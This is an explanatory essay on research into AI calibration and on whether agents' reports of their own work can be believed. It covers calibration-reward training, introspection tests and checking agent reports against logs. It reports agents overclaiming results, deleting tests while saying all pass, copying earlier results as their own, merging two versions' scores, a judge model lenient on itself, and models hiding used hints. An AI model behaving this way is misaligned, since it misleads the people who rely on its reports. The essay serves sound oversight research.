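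Miao and Ungar conclude that models encode how likely they are to be right but fail to report it. If that internal estimate counts as a model's held confidence, the inflated numbers it states are overclaims. But a researcher may be able to extract information that the model doesn't use. The two probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence level, which may explain some of the separation between their directions. Even when two directions are at right angles, the quantities they measure can still rise and fall together.

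Asking for the answer and the confidence together made the directions less similar. Using a different method to find the directions, Miao and Ungar measured a similarity of up to 0.26 when Qwen rated its confidence without solving the problem, and as low as −0.63 when it did both at once. They therefore had models answer and rate their confidence in separate runs, and adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

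The general pattern probably holds for small open models, since it appears in several families and on several sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues found a similar group of components in Qwen2.5-7B, and Miao and Ungar changed the confidence of instruction-tuned models using directions from base models. However, the components that matter differ between models. Neither team tested a leading commercial model, and outsiders generally can't, because the method requires access to the model's activations.

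### Rewarding calibrated reports

Instead of adjusting activations, developers can train a model to state better numbers. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which they called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

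z − (c − z)²

The first term rewards a right answer and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the model does best by stating c = p, because the Brier score is proper. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives only 0.20. The average reward when c = p is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

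The combined reward needs both terms. A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer receives 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the absurd answer could again do better than an honest one. An honest answer at 60% confidence would receive 0.6 minus an expected penalty of 0.67, or −0.07, while the absurd answer would still receive 0.

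A later paper, *Position* (2026), supports the reason for adding the second term, citing Damani and colleagues and Leng and colleagues as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. But RLCR does not always give a model useful confidence levels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, calibration error fell but AUROC, which measures discrimination, did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

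The reason seems to be that reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. If a model outputs 95% confidence almost every time, training can rarely reward a lower number, even where it would score higher. The model can still reduce its average error by switching between a few high numbers.

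The researchers address this by first showing the model a wide range of confidence levels. They have it attempt each question 50 times, then set each response's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model succeeds 30 times out of 50, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 is still 0.6. The model trains on equal numbers of examples at each target before reinforcement learning begins. Across 16 sets of questions, this improved both calibration and discrimination for RLCR and four similar methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

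Calibration training can have other drawbacks. In a comparison in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), RLCR had a lower calibration error on programming tasks but lost some accuracy. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that training lowered the calibration error of models that handle both images and text, but did not make their confidence depend more closely on their reasoning. Such a model might state a confidence level that suits the type of question even when its reasoning about the particular image is wrong.

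### A negative result

Another approach is to train a model to imitate examples of suitable confidence levels. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that initially stated close to maximum confidence in nearly every answer. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli had the model attempt each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set the confidence target by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most frequent answer was right.

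The training failed. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Removing the questions the model got wrong had also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to output "95 percent" confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change that was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same confidence levels shuffled among the questions stayed at chance, so the gain did not come merely from practice at stating numbers. But the retrained model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%, so it was still too sure of being wrong by 17 points and too sure of being right by 18. Accuracy again fell to about 50%.

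This result shows that a model needs examples of its own failures to learn when to state low confidence. It provides little evidence about larger models or about RLCR, which uses a reward instead of examples to imitate.

### Mistakes a model makes every time

Even successful training may teach a model less about its errors than the scores suggest. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They used questions about medicine, arithmetic and various academic subjects, and tested the models on topics left out of the training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers read this prediction from a probe instead of asking the model to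 state it.

They compared these predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were on one option, right or wrong, from 0 when all options are equally likely to 1 when one option has all the probability. The table shows both for some invented questions with four options, where A is always the right answer.

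| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, predictions followed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test topics were less like the training topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on other subjects.

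A model that relies on consistency predicts high accuracy for both the first and last questions in the table, because it has learned that an option it strongly favours is usually right. If 90% of its firm answers are right, predicting 0.9 for all of them is well calibrated on average, but doesn't identify the 10% that are wrong. If the questions change and only 60% of its firm answers are right, the model will be overconfident by 30 points, much like the doctor who moves from a clinic to a screening programme.

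Training text contains falsehoods as well as truths, and a model can learn either equally firmly, so you can't tell whether an answer is true from how strongly the model prefers it. When a model has firmly learned a falsehood, sampling more answers won't reveal the error, because they will all agree. Training the model to report its internal confidence honestly won't help either, because that confidence is itself too high.

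A model whose confidence follows its accuracy can catch such errors, because it has learned from its results which kinds of question it does badly on. But Yax and colleagues found that this ability developed later in training and extended only to similar questions. Cacioli's retrained model learned to give low confidence on new trivia questions that it usually got wrong, but it may have done so by following consistency instead. The questions had no fixed options, so the model may have given different wrong answers on different attempts.

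The ten models were small and answered without reasoning first. A model that reasons first might detect a contradiction that it would miss if it answered immediately. If it repeats the same mistake throughout its reasoning, it needs outside information, such as a database that contradicts the answer or a record of its results on similar questions.

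## Whether AI systems can be believed about their own work

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. It may work on a task for hours and then write a short report on what it did, whether it succeeded and how sure it is. The person who assigned the task often reads only this report.

An AI agent's report on its own work is harder to assess than the confidence a model states in a single answer. The report contains many claims, and some, such as "I ran all the tests", are about the agent's own actions, which can't be checked against an answer key. But software can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes, so an outsider can check the agent's account more thoroughly than a car owner can check a mechanic's.

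### Predicting whether the work succeeded

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well models estimate their chance of success on programming tasks. Three models attempted 100 tasks, which on average required changing 107 lines of code in four files. For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. Before the attempt, this agent could read the task and the existing code. After the attempt, it could also read the proposed changes. In another version, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The agent could only read files, so it could not run the tests that decided whether an attempt succeeded.

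| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far above the success rate, and the estimates did little to separate successes from failures. Those made beforehand did slightly better for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, compared with 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant, and if timing made no difference, the earlier estimates would still do better for all three models one time in eight.

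If the difference is real, it may be because plausible code raises the agent's confidence. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it could not confirm the exact name of a setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy-looking solution, but the solution failed.

Telling the agent to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models. In one case, an agent doing a standard review estimated an 85% chance that a one-line change would work. An agent told to look for bugs estimated 25%, because another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and the change did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked as well. The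 other two models lowered their estimates more for failures than for successes, but the difference was not significant.

Even the bug-hunting estimates had Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate every time would have scored better, at about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, although nobody knows that rate until some results are in.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points).

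The agents giving these estimates had not written the code. The experiment therefore shows that models are overconfident when they judge work like their own, but not whether an agent describes its own actions accurately.

### Reports that claim too much

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final answers with the work behind them. They had nine models carry out the request in the first message of each of 178 real sessions on K-Dense Web, a service where scientists give tasks to AI agents. This produced 1,602 runs. Three language models then judged every run. They read the request, the final answer and a summary of the agent's actions, and opened files the agent had produced.

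The judges could attach any of 16 tags for different failures. They used "overclaiming" most often, in 31.4% of their 4,806 assessments. It meant that the final answer overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. This is closer to overstatement, as the term is used here, because the judges compared the answer with the work and not with how confident the agent was.

Only about one in six of these cases also had the tag for fabrication, so most did not involve invented results. An agent can overstate its work less obviously, for instance by choosing the wrong statistical test and presenting the outcome as sound. When judges found serious statistical faults, they also found overclaiming 92% of the time.

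Checking its own work does not seem to be enough to keep a model from overclaiming. Claude Opus 5 checked its output about 24 times per run, while Gemma 4 31B checked less than once. Yet the judges still tagged Claude's answers for overclaiming in 32.6% of assessments, compared with 44.2% for Gemma's.

### When the judges disagree

The 31.4% figure hides a large disagreement about which runs deserved the tag.

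| Judges who tagged the run for overclaiming | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| One | 27.5% |
| Two | 14.0% |
| All three | 12.9% |

The share of runs that overclaimed is 54.4% if one judge's tag is enough, 26.9% if at least two judges must agree, and 12.9% if all three must. The tags were not random, because if each judge had tagged runs by chance at the overall rate, all three would have tagged only about 3% of runs. But half of the tagged runs had a tag from only one judge.

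Overclaiming is hard to judge because a judge has to know what the work supports, not just how the answer sounds. On a ten-point scale, the judges' scores differed by an average of 1.32 points for honesty and 0.59 for clarity of communication. Even so, the judges stated a confidence below 0.7 in only 1.5% of assessments. No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which judge was closest to an expert's view.

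Using three judges does not remove the bias of one. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and one of the nine models being judged. It was stricter than the other two judges but noticeably less strict with itself. Together, the three judges tagged its answers as overclaiming in just 6.4% of assessments. Even if it never tagged itself, the other two would have tagged only 9.6% of its answers on average, so self-favouritism cannot explain much of its low rate.

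The 32.6% figure for Claude Opus 5 is less secure because it could come mostly from one judge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored Claude's work 1.8 points lower than the other judges did, and if it tagged nearly all of Claude's answers, the other two could have tagged almost none. The judges tagged Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers in 68.2% of assessments, so whichever judge is left out, the other two must have tagged at least half of Gemini's answers on average.

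Which AI judge is more reliable can also depend on the subject. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) had models work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds, with a Claude model and a GPT model as judges. A human reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed. The human agreed with GPT in 14 of 17 disputed cases in a world based on Aristotle's physics, but with Claude in 10 of 12 in a world where force is proportional to speed.

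Model judges can therefore pick out reports that deserve a closer look and show that one agent overstates far more than another. But their verdicts don't establish how many reports contain overstatements, at least until people have checked a sample of them.

### Errors that agents overlook

Zhang also tested whether models notice their own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts in each world, including a third one, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. In each attempt, the model inferred rules from observations, restated them precisely and used them to make predictions. Then, in a fresh session, it reviewed this work for errors.

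When the earlier work contained an error, the review reported none in 5 of 6 attempts in the force world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's world and 10 of 15 in the shrinking world. Overall, the reviews reported an error in 8 of 30 flawed attempts. These samples are too small to compare the models or the worlds. Zhang's counts also cover only flawed attempts. If the reviews reported errors equally often in flawless attempts, their reports would not help distinguish flawed attempts from flawless ones.

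Agents can also miss signs of failure while they work. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents research problems from five recent papers, along with existing methods to improve on. The main agent, based on GPT-5, beat the best of these methods in only one of 15 runs. The researchers chose the following examples from long transcripts, so the examples show how agents overstate their progress but not how often.

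In one run, an agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when the system's average score was about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395. The agent made this remark, like its other optimistic ones, after changing the code or starting a new job, not after a test.

Another agent was waiting for a training job whose log had stopped growing at 12:57. It checked the log at least six times over the next eight hours and noticed that it had not changed, but suggested that the computer was delaying the output. The job had crashed. A log that stays the same for eight hours is much more likely if the job has crashed than if it is running, so the agent should have become steadily less confident that the job was still running.

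A third agent was building a system that finds images from text and text from images. One version scored 79.0% in one direction and 0.1% in the other, while a second version scored 0.1% in the first direction and 79.26% in the other. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method, although no version had achieved both.

### Whether models have special access to their own states

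Agents' reports might still deserve special trust if models had information about themselves that outsiders could not get. People seem to have such information about themselves, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognise in yourself without watching your own behaviour.

A model can also describe itself correctly by using information that is available to anyone. *Looking Inward*, a 2024 paper, introduced the standard way to check for this. Researchers record how model A behaves, then train both A and another model, B, on those records to predict what A would do in new situations. If A predicts its own behaviour better than B does, A probably has information that the records do not contain.

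*Looking Inward* (2024) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. This is still some of the main evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. Without the training, however, most models' predictions about themselves matched other models' behaviour about as well as their own. Only GPT-4o did better than always predicting the most common answer, and only barely.

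Other studies found that a model had no advantage over other models in reporting on itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 study that asked models about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than other models' judgements did. Models can also estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks each token, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that another model can do this equally well from the same prompt and text.

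*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the comparison to two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training made both much better at predicting their own behaviour, but each could predict the other's behaviour as well as the other could predict its own. According to the paper, earlier studies of a similar task had reached opposite conclusions.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That is a fair reading of these results. None of the tests described here measured whether an agent has privileged access to how well it did on a long piece of work.

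### Accurate self-prediction without introspection

Even a model that predicts itself better than any outsider may not be observing its own states. Suppose someone asks which city you would guess has more people, Rome or Madrid. You can make the guess and report it. A friend predicting your answer from a list of your past guesses might do worse, because your friend can't use your thought process. But making the guess doesn't tell you how you reached it or whether it is reliable.

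Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass the standard comparison in the same way, by working out what it would answer. They argue that to introspect in the strong sense, a model needs privileged access and must also represent something about its own processing, such as the fact that it guessed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a model that can predict itself and one that is aware of how it processes information.

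Some experiments do not even establish privileged access. In one, researchers sorted texts into two groups according to a model's activations, then showed the model examples and asked it to sort new texts. The model's success does not show that it knew its own activations, because Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well using only the words of the text. When they based the groups on a pattern in the activations that had no connection to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the larger group.

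In another experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added activations representing a concept to Claude models as they ran, and the models sometimes detected the change. A model could succeed by noticing only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added cases where only the prompt steered the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these cases as tampering, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. This does not refute the finding for Claude, which outsiders could not test in this way.

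Models also leave things out when they explain their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints to the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

An agent's report can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection, just as a thermometer's reading can, provided someone checks how often the agent's reports are right.

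### Checking reports against records

Suppose an agent writes: "I fixed the login bug. All 48 tests pass, and pages load 30% faster. I am 95% sure that nothing else has changed." A checker can start by splitting the report into claims and deciding what evidence would support each one.

| Claim | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The login bug is fixed | Repeat the steps that caused it | Supported |
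| All 48 tests pass | Run the tests and compare them with the original list | False: 46 pass, and the agent deleted two |
| Pages load 30% faster | Find both timings in the log and repeat them | Unsupported: the agent took no timing before the change |
| 95% sure that nothing else has changed | Compare how the program behaves before and after | Other features work, so the 95% goes into the agent's record |

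Sánchez calls a link between a claim and its evidence a receipt. Someone else must be able to open the cited file and find that it supports the claim, because an agent can cite a file that does not.

Sánchez wrote the paper with help from Fable 5, one of the models under study, and learned from the experience why each claim needs its own check. The model presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the study, including that the study had no questions requiring long chains of look-ups. The tone was the same for both, so a reader who checked only the numbers might have trusted the rest. When challenged, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This admission was also a self-report, and therefore weaker evidence than the study's files.

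Finding the right file does not prove that the agent did the work. During early testing of ResearchGym, an agent that could not generate some data copied results from previous runs into its own folder. A log of its commands exposed the copying, and rerunning the work in an empty folder would have too. The log should come from software that the agent cannot edit. The checker should also read it for things the report omits, such as deleted tests. Claims that combine several results need a single rerun that produces all of them. Such a rerun would have caught the agent that reported two versions of an image search system as one.

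A language model can do much of the matching if it quotes the passage it relies on. One of Zhang's judges sometimes accused a text of using forbidden words that did not appear in it, and a simple search can catch this. When judges disagreed on more than 25% of their verdicts, Zhang had a human review the disputed cases. People should also check some verdicts on which the judges agree. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether the agent would succeed at each programming task before it tried. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

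The checker can then keep a record for each agent. The record should show how many of the agent's flat claims were supported, unsupported or false. For claims with a stated probability, the checker can calculate a Brier score and compare it with the score the agent would get by always stating its usual success rate. The record should also show whether each report mentioned the failures in the log, because an agent could otherwise earn a good score by reporting only trivial successes.

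A few accurate reports are weak evidence that an agent's reports are reliable. An agent that makes false claims in 10% of its reports has a 35% chance of making none in ten reports, and about a 4% chance of making none in 30. The checker should choose reports at random and keep separate records for different kinds of work, since an agent that reports accurately on small repairs may not report accurately on a week of research.

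These records can also help identify why an agent overstated a claim. Researchers seldom know what evidence a person had, but an agent's log records most of what the agent found during the task. If the log contains a failed test and the agent reports that every test passed, the evidence did not support the claim. To find out whether the agent misread the result or exaggerated, the checker could restart two copies from the same point in the log. One would write a report for a client, and the other would state a probability for each claim under a proper scoring rule. If only the report for the client sounded certain, the agent was probably exaggerating.
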